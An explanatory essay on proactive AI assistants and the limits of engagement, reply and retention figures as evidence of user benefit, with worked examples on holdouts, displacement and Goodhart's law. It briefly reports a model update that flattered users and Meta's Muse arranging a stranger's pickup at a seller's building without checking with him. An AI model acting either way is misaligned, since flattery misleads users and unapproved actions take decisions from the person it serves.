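# Do proactive AI assistants help their users? What message, reply and usage counts can and cannot show

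## What proactive assistants send and what their makers count

An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and answers questions or does jobs on a computer, such as drafting an email or booking a table. Until recently, nearly all of them responded only when a person opened the app and typed a request. A proactive assistant also starts conversations itself. It might send a summary of the day at seven in the morning, or a text at noon about a bill that has gone up.

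Proactive outreach means any message, suggestion or alert that a system sends without a request from the user at that moment. Many such messages follow from a standing instruction. In *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*, Sood (2026) gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to watch a product and later gets a text when the price drops. The text counts as outreach because the assistant determined when to send it, even though the user had asked for it, perhaps weeks earlier.

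The deployer is the company or institution that runs the system and decides what it sends. It sees almost everything that happens inside its own software but very little of what happens afterwards in the user's life. Most of the figures deployers publish therefore describe use, and it is harder to determine whether the messages leave people better off.

### Kinds of outreach

Most proactive messages fall into one of six kinds.

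- Daily briefings gather what a person may need to know for the day. Duet, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic, sends a short one each morning on the most important items across the user's connected apps, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026).
- Reminders concern something the user already has to do. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, mentions nudges to answer a message before the deadline stated in it.
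- Check-ins comment on how something is going, or ask. In an August essay that Fortune (2026) quoted, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives feedback.
- Follow-ups report on a job that the user handed over earlier. Muse, the assistant from Meta (2026), comes back when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before it buys something.
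- Suggestions during work appear while the user is in the middle of a task. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can show a possible next message in the box where the user types, and pressing Tab accepts it, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain.
- Risk alerts warn of a possible problem. In the same notes OpenAI describes credit monitoring that alerts users to a new account or address on their credit report, which can be a sign that someone else is borrowing in their name.

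Briefings, reminders and follow-ups can overlap. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat program Slack, has an "ambient" setting that combines all three. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it passes on news from elsewhere in the organization and follows up on threads that people have forgotten.

Messages also differ in how much the system does by itself. The survey *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026) orders systems from those that only inform, through those that recommend an action or ask for approval, to those that act in software or in the physical world without asking. A request for approval stalls the job until the user answers, so the design almost guarantees a high reply rate, while a morning briefing can be fully useful without any reply. Their reply rates are therefore very weak evidence of which one people value more.

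### Where the idea comes from

Software that takes the initiative is much older than the language models behind these products. In the late 1990s, interface designers disagreed about whether to focus on better tools for people to operate directly or on agents that would do things for them. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, argued for combining the two in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the next step. His example was LookOut, a scheduling aid that used the email on the user's screen and offered to put meetings in the calendar.

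LookOut could only estimate whether the user wanted help. Horvitz proposed weighing the expected benefits of stepping in against the expected drawbacks, which is still the starting point for rules about when to send a message. Another of the twelve principles is that automation should add real value over what people can do with the controls themselves. Judging that value requires a comparison with working without the automation, which usage counts don't provide. Mutlu still presents Horvitz's paper as the field's foundation in a University of Wisconsin lecture on the timing of proactive systems.

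Lee traces the phrase "proactive computing" to the computer scientist David Tennenhouse's call for systems that "anticipate our needs and take action on our behalf". Much of what researchers built afterwards fell short of that. Some systems adapted to the present situation, like a phone that goes silent during a meeting. Others made predictions, such as where a person would go next. Lee argues that a prediction does not determine what the system should do. A system that correctly forecasts that someone will be stressed this afternoon must still choose whether to send a notification, suggest rest, wait or stay silent. Because of this "prediction-to-action gap", as Lee calls it, a system can predict accurately and still send useless messages.

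Language models let assistants detect and write about more things. LookOut handled meetings, while Pulse, a daily feed that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025, drew on a person's chats and calendar. The examples in Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* range from research on Halloween costumes to a list of pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where the user would soon be having dinner.

A year later three large companies brought out assistants that act as well as inform. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026, in its own app and inside WhatsApp, free for most uses. On September 29 OpenAI introduced Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. At first only subscribers to its more expensive plans could have one. On October 28 OpenAI began letting dots text users, starting in the US, and on December 2 it extended dots to the $20-a-month Plus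 plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Anthropic has offered Duet, the least available of the three, as a research preview by waitlist since October 21, starting with US subscribers to two of its paid plans.

Cost had held Dots back. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its newer models handles the more challenging everyday tasks at about one-seventh the cost of GPT-6 Astra, which Dots first ran on. Proactive messages are therefore getting cheaper for companies to send, but they take users as long to read as before.

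### The case for speaking first

Supporters of outreach argue that an assistant that waits to be asked helps only people who notice that they need something, know that the assistant can provide it, and manage to ask. Lee calls this the burden of initiation. Siegler calls it the "blank page" problem and thinks that language models made it worse, since people who can ask for anything may feel overwhelmed and ask for nothing. On this account, many people try one idea that a friend gave them and are left with little more than a demo, and a message that proposes a second use gets them past that point.

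Siegler also argues that proactive assistants can help with tedious tasks. People could do most of these themselves, such as answering an email or finding an older thread that bears on a question, but they put them off, sometimes until it is too late. An assistant that reminds them in time and does half the work might save only five minutes on a task, but Siegler reckons the minutes add up quickly over many tasks.

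Both arguments are plausible, and the second points to a measurable benefit. Siegler, an enthusiast who invests for a living, offers a few weeks of personal use as evidence. The arithmetic also counts the time saved but leaves out the time spent handling messages. If a user gets thirty pings for every one that saves five minutes, and each takes ten seconds to read and dismiss, the user saves no time overall. Siegler does warn that an assistant that is too proactive, or too "creepy" in what it has inferred, will annoy people into switching it off.

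The blank-page argument conflates the claim that people miss help they would have wanted with the claim that outreach is the key to "keeping them going", meaning that they continue to use the product. A message can keep people using the product without giving them help they wanted.

### From trigger to outcome

In an example from OpenAI's December 2 announcement, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Getting from the price cut to the money in the user's account takes seven steps, and the deployer can count something at almost every one.

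| Link | In the example | What a deployer can count | Kind of metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The store cuts the price | Events detected, alerts raised | Volume |
| Message generated | The dot checks the policy and writes to the user | Drafts written | Volume |
| Message sent | A text goes to the user's phone | Messages sent, people contacted | Volume |
| Message seen | The user reads it | Share opened | Response |
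| Message answered | The user approves | Share answered or accepted | Response |
| Acted on | The refund request goes to the store | Share that leads to a completed task | Response |
| Better outcome | The user has $300 that they would otherwise have missed | Nothing, without a comparison | User benefit |

A volume metric counts activity, such as messages sent, sessions, alerts raised or active users. A response metric is the share of messages that people open, answer, accept or act on. Retention is the share of users who are still using the product after a given time. It does not correspond to any single link, because people stay or leave for many reasons at once. The term "engagement" covers all three.

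Some messages drop out at every step between being sent and helping the user. The user may be asleep, the request may fail, or the store may not match prices. A figure from an early step therefore always looks better than one from a later step. Response metrics are also too low because they miss people who benefit without responding. For example, someone might read on a locked screen that their internet bill has risen, then phone the provider without opening or answering the alert.

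Most of what the makers count is in the upper rows of the table or falls outside it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* describes how often people use ChatGPT and how broad a range of tasks they use it for. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a feed of "usage and engagement data" for business customers, totaled by organization and by day. A newer Anthropic feature also reports what work a team gets done with Claude, what it costs and where sessions run into problems.

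OpenAI's LifeVal, introduced in November 2026, reaches the sixth link. According to Forlini, it tracks how well agents perform tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Measuring competence is useful, since an assistant that botches the refund request doesn't help the user. But an agent can order groceries perfectly for someone who didn't need the prompt to order them.

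A successful message sometimes lowers the counts. For example, Anthropic added optional break reminders to Claude in July 2026, and when one works, the user ends the session.

### User benefit and how to measure it

User benefit, the last link, is how much better off the user is with the outreach than without it, after accounting for its downsides for the user. The comparison with no outreach matters, as the invented example below shows.

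Suppose an assistant reminds 1,000 people to pay a credit card bill, and 900 of them pay on time. The deployer could report that 90 percent of reminders were followed by an on-time payment. But if 880 of those people would have paid on time anyway, the reminders produced only 20 of the payments. If a late fee is $30, they saved users $600 in total, or 60 cents per message. Each message also takes time, interrupts and annoys, even when the person ignores it. All 1,000 people received one, and 980 of them got no benefit from it. An average saving of 60 cents may still be worth an interruption, but that is much less clear than it seemed from the 90 percent figure.

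Nobody can observe the 880. Each person either got the reminder or did not, and the payment records look the same whether or not the reminder caused the payment. Deployers instead use a proxy measure, something easier to measure than the outcome they care about. They have decent reasons to do so, because clicks and return visits arrive within days, cover every user and cost almost nothing to collect, while savings, health or grades take months to change and mostly leave no trace in the app.

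In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is a reasonable inference for a product that waits for people to open it, though habit could produce the same pattern. The inference is weaker when the product sends the first message, because some returns are then responses to that message, and the company can raise the number of returns by sending more messages.

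Estimating the missing 880 requires a comparison group that shows what similar users would do without the reminder. Users who switched reminders off may not be similar, because they may be unusually organized or unusually fed up. Users who never reply also differ from those who do, in ways that have nothing to do with the message.

In a randomized trial, a computer randomly decides which users get the reminder and which join a holdout group that doesn't, so users no longer choose. Because the assignment is unrelated to users' traits, large groups will have about the same share of forgetful, rich and busy people. They will also be similar in traits that nobody thought to record, which statistical adjustment can't reliably correct for afterwards. If the groups later differ in on-time payments, the only explanations left are the reminder and luck.

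Chance differences between groups shrink as the groups grow. With 1,000 people in each group and payment rates of 90 and 88 percent, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the typical size of a gap that chance alone produces) is about 1.4 percentage points, so a true benefit of two points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error is about 0.44 points, and a two-point benefit is easy to distinguish from chance. One would expect a reminder to have a small benefit, which a deployer with millions of users can detect but a small study cannot.

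The comparison has to include everyone the coin assigned, even people who never opened a message. Dropping those people from the outreach group would undo the random assignment, because the group's more attentive members would then be compared with the whole holdout group. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcome between everyone assigned to get messages and everyone assigned not to, whether or not they replied. In the credit card example, it is two percentage points.

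## Reading the usage figures that companies publish

It can be hard to tell which step between trigger and outcome a published figure describes. Five questions help, and readers can often answer the first four from a press release and one or two news reports.

1. What does the figure count? "Users" may be people who installed an app, created an account, opened it or typed something into it.
2. Out of whom? If 80 percent of raters liked a message but only 2 percent of recipients rated it, the company knows what very few people think.
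3. Who started the contact? If the assistant did, the company can raise the figure by sending more messages.
4. What else was pushing the number up? Advertising, novelty and a more prominent button all bring people in.
5. Would the figure look different if the outreach were useless?

A usage figure is evidence that an assistant's messages are useful only to the extent that useful messages would make the figure more likely than useless ones would. Suppose a reader thinks the messages are equally likely to be useful or useless. The reader guesses that useful messages would come with impressive first-month figures 90 percent of the time, and that useless messages from a well-advertised product would do so 60 percent of the time. Impressive figures should then raise the reader's confidence that the messages are useful from 50 percent to 60 percent (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.6). Most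 disagreements about usage figures are about how often useless messages would come with impressive figures.

### Muse's accounts and daily users

Meta's Muse is a good first case because figures about it come from Meta, an outside research firm and internal data that journalists reviewed. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts on October 21, 2026, six weeks after the launch, that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. This is strong evidence of Muse's reach and of people's willingness to try an AI agent, but almost no evidence about its messages, because people create an account before they receive any. At most, some of them had heard good things from earlier users.

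*Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case* (Hutchinson, 2026) refers to the accounts as downloads. The numbers of accounts and downloads are close. Sensor Tower, which estimates how many people use apps, put US downloads at 10.2 million, according to *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026). But some people download an app and never finish setting it up, and others may use Muse only inside WhatsApp, so a percentage of accounts can differ a good deal from a percentage of downloads.

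Meta also advertised Muse heavily. By Sensor Tower's estimate, Muse accounted for 23 percent of Meta's own advertising spending in September and 39 percent in the first weeks of October. *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (Dominguez, 2026) claims that Muse got an estimated 2.8 million downloads in its first 12 days with "zero ad spend". The claim seems to rest on the fact that Muse's first television ad ran on the weekend of September 19. Meta could have spent nearly a quarter of its September advertising money on Muse in the last ten or so days of the month, but it seems more likely that some online ads ran earlier. People who came because of an ad are still real users, but their number reflects Meta's budget as well as their need for an agent, and a smaller company with an equally good product would report far fewer.

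Zuckerberg also said that about 25 percent of people who have set up Muse "use it on any given day". That wording is in the official English transcript, which Hutchinson quotes. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) instead reports that a quarter of Muse's adopters use it daily. The Chinese finance site Eastmoney made the same change within a single page, *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (东方财富网, 2026). Its translation of the call keeps "any given day", but the summary at the top reports that 25 percent of users use Muse every day.

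Meta's figure shows that a quarter of people use Muse on any given day, but the share who use it every day could be anything from zero to 25 percent. Out of 100 people, the same 25 might use it every day while the other 75 have abandoned it, or all 100 might take turns, each using it once every four days. Someone judging Muse would want to know which pattern is closer to the truth, since the first suggests a product that a minority depends on and the second a product that many people find handy now and then.

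The 25 percent figure is probably accurate. Sensor Tower counted about 2.5 million daily users on October 16, roughly a quarter of its estimate for downloads. But the share may not last. Muse had passed 5 million downloads by October 1 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*) and 10 million in the US by about October 18, so around half of the downloads behind the 25 percent were less than three weeks old. People explore a new app in their first days, so the daily share may well drop once newcomers make up less of the total.

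### People who used Muse without a prompt

None of this shows who started the contact. The best clue is in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on Meta's internal data from around the end of September. More than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week, and more than 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt, meaning a question or an instruction. The Information's summary of the data doesn't include what the others did. A million is a reasonable guess for how many others there were, but the number is uncertain because both figures are minimums.

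People who open an app that only answers questions and type nothing probably get little from it. An assistant that sends the first message can help people who never type. One person might read a price alert and buy the item for less, while another might tap the same alert only to clear it from the screen. Depending on how Meta defines use, both could be among the 4 million and missing from the 3 million. The figures therefore don't show how many of the extra million people were idle and how many Muse helped.

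The larger count is also easier for Meta to raise. If Muse sends twice as many alerts, more people will tap one in a given week, even if the extra alerts are worthless. Prompts are harder to inflate this way, although a prompt can also be a reply to a message. A more informative report would separate people who opened Muse on their own, people who arrived through a notification and people who received messages without opening anything. Even then, some people who arrived through a notification would have opened the app that day anyway, a problem known as displacement.

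### Retention and purchases

Retention is better evidence than the number of accounts, because people who find an assistant useless or annoying can leave. Sensor Tower estimated that 30 percent of US users returned seven days after installing Muse, compared with an average of 19 percent for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. After 14 days the figures were 23 and 16 percent. Muse's lead is large enough to take seriously, but people who install a new product in its first weeks are probably keener than people who install ChatGPT almost four years after its release. Muse can also send a notification on the seventh day, and the estimate doesn't separate users who returned because of one from those who returned unprompted.

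In the Eastmoney translation, Zuckerberg adds that retention among early users gets better the longer they have used Muse. This can happen without Muse improving for anyone. Suppose 100 people start, 50 quit in the first week and 10 of the remaining 50 quit in the second. Weekly retention has risen from 50 to 80 percent, but only because the least interested people left first. To tell whether Muse had improved, Meta would need to compare people who joined in September with people who joined in October, each at the same number of days after joining.

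Zuckerberg also told analysts that Muse stood at "more than twice the level that Threads started at", referring to Meta's text-based social network. In the Chinese translation, the comparison is about retention. That makes more sense than the reading Osmonbekov suggests by quoting it directly after the number of accounts, which is that Muse gained accounts twice as fast. Muse can't have done so, because Threads launched on July 5, 2023 and, by Sensor Tower's figures, passed 10 million US downloads by the end of that month, while Muse needed about 40 days. If the comparison is about retention, readers would still need the actual rates, because "twice" could mean 60 percent against 30, or 10 percent against 5.

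Shopping was the most common use. In 东方财富网's translation, over a quarter of users did something related to shopping, and their orders averaged more than $200. Purchases are Meta's strongest evidence of serious use, because people don't usually trust software with $200 just out of curiosity. But the average may be well above a typical order because it includes travel. For example, nine orders of $40 and one flight for $1,700 average $206. Many of the buyers might also have bought the same things on a shop's own website, in which case Muse only saved them a few minutes.

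Most people use Muse for free, so the money doesn't show that they would pay for it. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Meta would therefore benefit from a sale whether or not the purchase was good for the buyer. Subscriptions are more direct evidence of willingness to pay. People pay for ChatGPT plans that include Dots, for example, but those plans include many other features, and a subscriber may have joined for the coding tools.

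Two other details from the launch show how activity can differ from benefit. According to Zuckerberg, Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, said that no other service had sent so much traffic through a connector. An agent that checks a balance every hour makes 168 requests a week, whether or not its user looks at the result. EconoTimes reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto seller, had let Muse answer Facebook Marketplace messages without asking him each time. Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard, but Robb had expected it to check with him before anyone came to his building. Meta found no breach of its privacy controls. A count of completed tasks would presumably include the pickup as a success.

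A more basic problem is that none of these numbers separates Muse's outreach from the work people ask it to do, and a lot of shopping probably begins with a request. Even if Muse saves its users hours every week, the published figures can't show whether its unrequested messages contributed anything. Finding out would require a holdout group of users who have Muse but don't get those messages.

### Chatbots that follow up

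Meta was testing such messages more than a year before Muse. In July 2025 Business Insider reported, from leaked documents, that contractors were helping to train chatbots made in Meta's AI Studio to message people first and bring up earlier conversations. The project's stated aims included value for users, re-engagement and retention. According to Meta, a bot would follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages. If the first follow-up got no answer, the bot would stop.

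The limits protect people who aren't interested, but they also make reply rates look better. In an invented example, 1,000 people get a first follow-up and 200 answer. Only those 200 later get a second one, and 120 of them answer. The reply rate rises from 20 percent to 60 percent, although the second message may be no better than the first. The bots have stopped writing to the 800 people who were least likely to reply. Even the original 1,000 were a select group, since each of them had recently sent the bot at least five messages.

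For a company in this position, the share of people who turn follow-ups off and the share who answer the first one are more informative than an average over all messages. Neither measures benefit, but rules about whom to contact later don't improve these figures the way they improve the average.

Meta's project aimed partly to increase re-engagement and retention. A rise in either would show that the messages worked as the team intended, but not whether people were glad to return.

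### "Strong engagement" and the end of ChatGPT Pulse

In June 2026 OpenAI retired Pulse, its daily feed of research for ChatGPT users. OpenAI's notice, *ChatGPT Pulse*, is unusually explicit in treating usage as evidence of value. OpenAI says it saw "strong engagement" with tasks after adding them to Pulse, "showing that people value having a dedicated place for proactive work". Tasks are jobs that users schedule in advance, such as a recurring briefing or a reminder.

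In the notice, OpenAI doesn't say how strong the engagement was or what it counted. The users were also an unusual group, because Pulse was available only to subscribers to Pro, an expensive ChatGPT plan, who had turned on ChatGPT's memory. They had set up the tasks themselves, so they were opening results they had asked for. OpenAI had also just put the tasks where these users already went for their morning updates, and a more visible position increases clicks on almost anything.

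OpenAI could have tested its inference about the dedicated place with a simple comparison. It could have put tasks inside Pulse for a random half of users, left them where they were for the other half, and counted how many users in each half still had useful tasks running months later. The notice doesn't mention such a test. OpenAI then closed the dedicated place, despite strong engagement with the tasks in it, and told users to schedule a daily briefing instead. It may have had good reasons, such as the cost of doing research every night for people who might not read it.

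When OpenAI launched Pulse, it said in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) that the feed was meant "not to keep you scrolling". Each update lasted a single day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question, which kept the feed short. That rule also gives people a reason to check every morning, and saves and follow-up questions count as engagement, so a design that limits scrolling can still raise usage figures.

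The evidence at launch came from college students who had tried Pulse early. One of them, Isaac Seiler, was planning time off during a grant period in Taiwan, and Pulse gave him advice on when train tickets go on sale. Seiler wrote that he would never have come across the information otherwise. This is weak evidence because OpenAI picked it from the students' favorites. But it is the right kind of statement because, unlike a count of clicks on Pulse cards, however large, it compares what happened with what would have happened without the message.

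Many of the students began to find Pulse useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. The retirement notice similarly says that proactive features work best when users can steer them, and scheduled tasks give users more of that control. This lesson is plausible, and other deployers could check it by comparing outreach that users set up themselves with outreach that the system picks for them.

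Ten months before the notice, OpenAI had set itself a more demanding standard, writing in its August 2025 statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It had recently seen how quick feedback can mislead, when an update earlier that year made the model too agreeable and it sometimes told people what sounded nice instead of what would help. OpenAI withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback and said it was working on better ways to tell whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, since a person can like an answer that turns out not to help. The Pulse notice reports no long-term measure of that kind, and the "strong engagement" it does report is much closer to a quick reaction.

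Companies disagree on whether it is good for people to spend more time with an assistant. On the October call, according to the Eastmoney translation, Zuckerberg presented it as progress that the average time people spent on the Meta AI chatbot had doubled since new models began arriving in April. By OpenAI's reasoning, that could mean people were getting twice as much done, or that each job was taking twice as long.

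OpenAI's statement also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which are themselves proactive messages. The pop-up in the announcement had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". If OpenAI judged the reminders by how many people pressed "This was helpful", it would miss the people who found them irritating, who had no button for saying so. It would quite possibly also miss the people the reminders helped most, who might have taken the advice and put the phone down without pressing anything.

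### Satisfaction scores on a customer-service dashboard

Businesses that buy proactive assistants face the same difficulties with their own dashboards. Ada sells AI agents that handle customer service. A business can have its agent speak first on a web page, for instance by asking "Need help checking your order status?" on the page with its contact details. Ada's *Messaging Proactive Outreach* lists five metrics for such messages:

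- the number of conversations that a message started
- their share of all conversations
- the share of them that the AI agent resolved by itself
- "containment", the share that did not go on to a human
- customer satisfaction, the share of positive ratings among the conversations that users rated.

Ada's system creates a conversation only when a visitor clicks to open the chat, so people who ignore the message don't affect the last three rates. Suppose 10,000 visitors see a message, 300 click, 60 of those leave a rating and 48 of the ratings are positive. The dashboard shows 80 percent satisfaction, a score that leaves out the 9,700 visitors who didn't click. Among the 300 who did, the share who were satisfied could be anywhere from 16 percent, if everyone who left no rating was unhappy, to 96 percent, if they were all happy.

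This matters when a business decides how often to show the message, which Ada lets it set to once per session or every page load. Showing the message on every page might bring in a few more clicks but interrupt thousands more people, and the satisfaction score could stay at 80 percent.

Under Ada's definition, a conversation counts as contained even if the visitor gives up and closes the window, because it never went on to a human. A high containment rate might therefore include many customers who gave up as well as those who solved their problem. The share of conversations started by a message can also rise without more people getting help. Many visitors to a contact page have already decided to get in touch, and the message may simply reach them before they open the chat themselves.

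The dashboard is still useful for narrower purposes. If two wordings of a message go to similar visitors and one leads to many more resolved conversations, a business has good reason to prefer it. If nearly every conversation from one message is passed to a human, something in that message or the agent's instructions probably needs fixing. To learn whether speaking first helps its customers, the business would also have to count everyone who saw the message and check whether they later phoned, complained or returned with the same question less often than similar visitors who did not see it.

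## How replies can rise while users gain nothing

People can reply to an assistant more often even when its messages are no more useful to them. This can happen in at least seven ways, and a deployer can check its own data for signs of each.

### Sending more messages

A deployer that sends 1,000 messages and gets replies to 10 percent of them has 100 replies. If it sends 3,000 and the reply rate falls to 5 percent, it has 150. Replies rise by half, but unanswered messages rise from 900 to 2,850. A rise in total replies combined with a fall in replies per message is the sign of this mechanism.

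A system designed only to get the next response will always send a message, because even a poor one might get a response. *Should I send this notification* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about Twitter's phone notifications and reports a 33-day randomized test. Normally, a filter held back notifications that the user seemed unlikely to open. Without the filter, Twitter sent 16.8 percent more notifications and the share that users opened fell by 12 percent, so total opens rose by only about 2.8 percent. When Twitter also raised the daily limit by two, it sent 25 percent more notifications than normal and got about 5.6 percent more opens. Users were therefore about a fifth as likely to open an extra notification as an ordinary one.

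The number of people using Twitter each day also rose, by 0.5 percent in the version with the higher limit, but that number includes anyone who opened a notification.

### Replacing sessions that users would have started

Displacement is harder to spot, because the replies are real and total sessions do rise. In an invented example, 1,000 users start 2,000 sessions a week. Their assistant then begins sending each of them a message a day, or 7,000 a week in total, and gets 1,400 replies, each of which starts a session. The sessions that users start themselves fall to 1,200. The deployer counts 2,600 sessions, an increase of 30 percent, and can truthfully report that its messages start more than half of them. But only 600 sessions are additional, because the other 800 replies replaced sessions that users would have started anyway, perhaps an hour later.

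If replies rise while users start fewer sessions themselves, the replies may be replacing those sessions. A holiday week could also reduce self-started sessions, so the deployer needs a holdout group that gets no proactive messages to estimate how much of the fall the messages caused.

Suppose a tenth of the 600 additional sessions save the user 10 minutes each and the rest save nothing. Users then gain 600 minutes a week. If each message takes 15 seconds of attention, the 7,000 messages take up 1,750 minutes, so users lose 1,150 minutes overall. Each user spends 1 minute 45 seconds a week on messages, and at most 60 of the 1,000 save any time.

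The messages break even when they cost 600 minutes in total, which is 36,000 seconds, or about 5 seconds per message.

| Attention per message | Total attention cost | Net result for users |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,750 minutes | 1,150 minutes lost |
| 10 seconds | 1,167 minutes | 567 minutes lost |
| 5 seconds | 583 minutes | 17 minutes gained |
| 2 seconds | 233 minutes | 367 minutes gained |

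A deployer that overlooked displacement would apply the one-in-ten success rate to all 1,400 replies. It would count 1,400 minutes saved and conclude that the messages were worthwhile if each took less than 12 seconds of a user's time. The example may undervalue the messages, since it gives the 800 displaced sessions no extra value. A session at eight in the morning can be worth more than the same session at noon if a deadline falls in between.

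Meta ran into displacement with a daily Instagram notification that lists new stories, which are short-lived posts from accounts a person follows. Meta used to send the notification to people who a model predicted would click (Meta, 2022). This raised the click rate, but many of the notifications went to very active users who would have seen the stories anyway. To find out whom the notification influenced, Meta randomly dropped half of the eligible notifications and compared how likely people were to be active with and without one.

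The two approaches can choose different people. One user might open Instagram on 95 percent of days without the notification and 96 percent with it, while another might open it on 20 percent of days without it and 30 percent with it. The first may click more often, but the notification changes the second user's behavior ten times as much. By selecting people for the added effect, Meta sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. This is good evidence that many of the earlier notifications had achieved little, even by Meta's own measure, but weaker evidence about benefit to users, because the outcome was still whether people used Instagram.

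Advertisers have the same problem. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large field experiments on eBay's search ads. For searches that didn't name eBay, most of the ad spending went on frequent users, whose purchases the ads did not influence. New and infrequent users did respond, but the average return on ads for these searches was negative.

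### Hearing from people who were already doing well

An assistant that reminds students to study will probably get most of its replies from conscientious students. As it sends more reminders, it gets more replies from students with good grades, so a chart of grades against replies slopes upward even if the reminders do nothing. If this is the explanation, the students who reply will already have had better grades before the first reminder. Comparing them at the end of the term with students who didn't reply would count that earlier difference as part of the reminders' effect.

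### Writing only to people who are likely to answer

Using the reply rate instead of the number of replies prevents a deployer from looking good just by sending more messages. But, as with Meta's follow-up bots, the deployer can raise the rate by no longer messaging people who rarely reply, or by avoiding times when people rarely reply. The number of replies then stays flat or falls.

In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) report enough counts to separate the two effects. They added a filter to a tool that suggests code while a developer types. The filter used signs such as typing speed, pauses and how many recent suggestions the developer had accepted to estimate the chance that the developer would accept the next one, and withheld it if that chance was 10 percent or less.

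| | Before the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions for a suggestion | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Suggestions withheld | 0 | 768 |
| Suggestions shown | 2,319 | 1,422 |
| Suggestions accepted | 427 | 486 |
| Accepted, as a share of those shown | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| Accepted, as a share of all occasions | 18.4% | 22.2% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but much of the rise follows from showing fewer suggestions. At the old acceptance rate, developers would have accepted about 403 of the 2,190 suggestions. A perfect filter would have withheld only suggestions they didn't want, leaving 403 acceptances out of 1,422, or 28 percent. Withholding suggestions can therefore account for about 10 of the 16 percentage points without any developer accepting more of them.

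The other six points come from 83 acceptances beyond the expected 403, and their cause is unclear. Developers may have paid more attention to suggestions once they saw fewer bad ones, or they may have had easier tasks. They may also have become used to the tool, since most had not used an AI plugin in their code editor before. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so it can't separate these explanations. The statistical test gives an extremely small p-value, but it treats the suggestions as independent when they came mainly from nine active developers.

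Al Awad and colleagues didn't measure the developers' output, so the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the developers wrote more or better code or finished sooner. The filter does seem to have spared them some interruptions. The number of suggestions they saw and didn't accept fell from 1,892 to 936, while the number they accepted rose slightly. This is probably a real benefit, but nobody knows how many minutes it saved.

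*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports a similar pattern in the code editor Cursor. A new model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions and has a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changes (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Again, any benefit would come mostly from fewer unwanted suggestions.

Jackson and colleagues also describe a simplified version of their training, in which the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 percent. One accepted suggestion therefore offsets three rejected ones. That ratio is a judgment about the value of users' attention, and a deployer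 could check it by comparing the time accepted suggestions save with the time rejected ones waste.

The response rate can also rise while the number of responses falls. In one version of the Twitter test, the system sent 13.1 percent fewer notifications and the open rate rose by 14.5 percent, but total opens fell by about half a percent and daily users by 0.34 percent. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) also reports fewer notifications and a higher click rate. From those two facts alone, we can't tell whether total clicks rose, fell or stayed the same.

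### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An acceptance rate can be a decent sign of usefulness when nobody is trying to raise it, because users then accept suggestions mainly for their usefulness. A team trying hard to raise the rate, or a program optimized to raise it, will also find ways to do so without making the suggestions more useful.

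In *When to Show a Suggestion*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) apply the law to acceptance rates. They used records from 535 programmers working with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to estimate the effect of filtering suggestions. In their most aggressive example, the filter hides 52.9 percent of suggestions, 91.3 percent of which programmers would have rejected.

Programmers had accepted about 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The filter would hide 529 of the 1,000, including about 46 that programmers had accepted. That would leave 179 acceptances out of 471 suggestions, so the acceptance rate would rise from 22.5 to 38 percent even though programmers would lose a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. (Mozannar and colleagues put the new rate at 45.6 percent and expected that to be an overestimate. Their formula subtracts too few of the hidden acceptances.) The filter could still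 be worth having if the other 483 hidden suggestions were distracting enough. The researchers write that only a study with users could show whether the filter makes programmers more productive.

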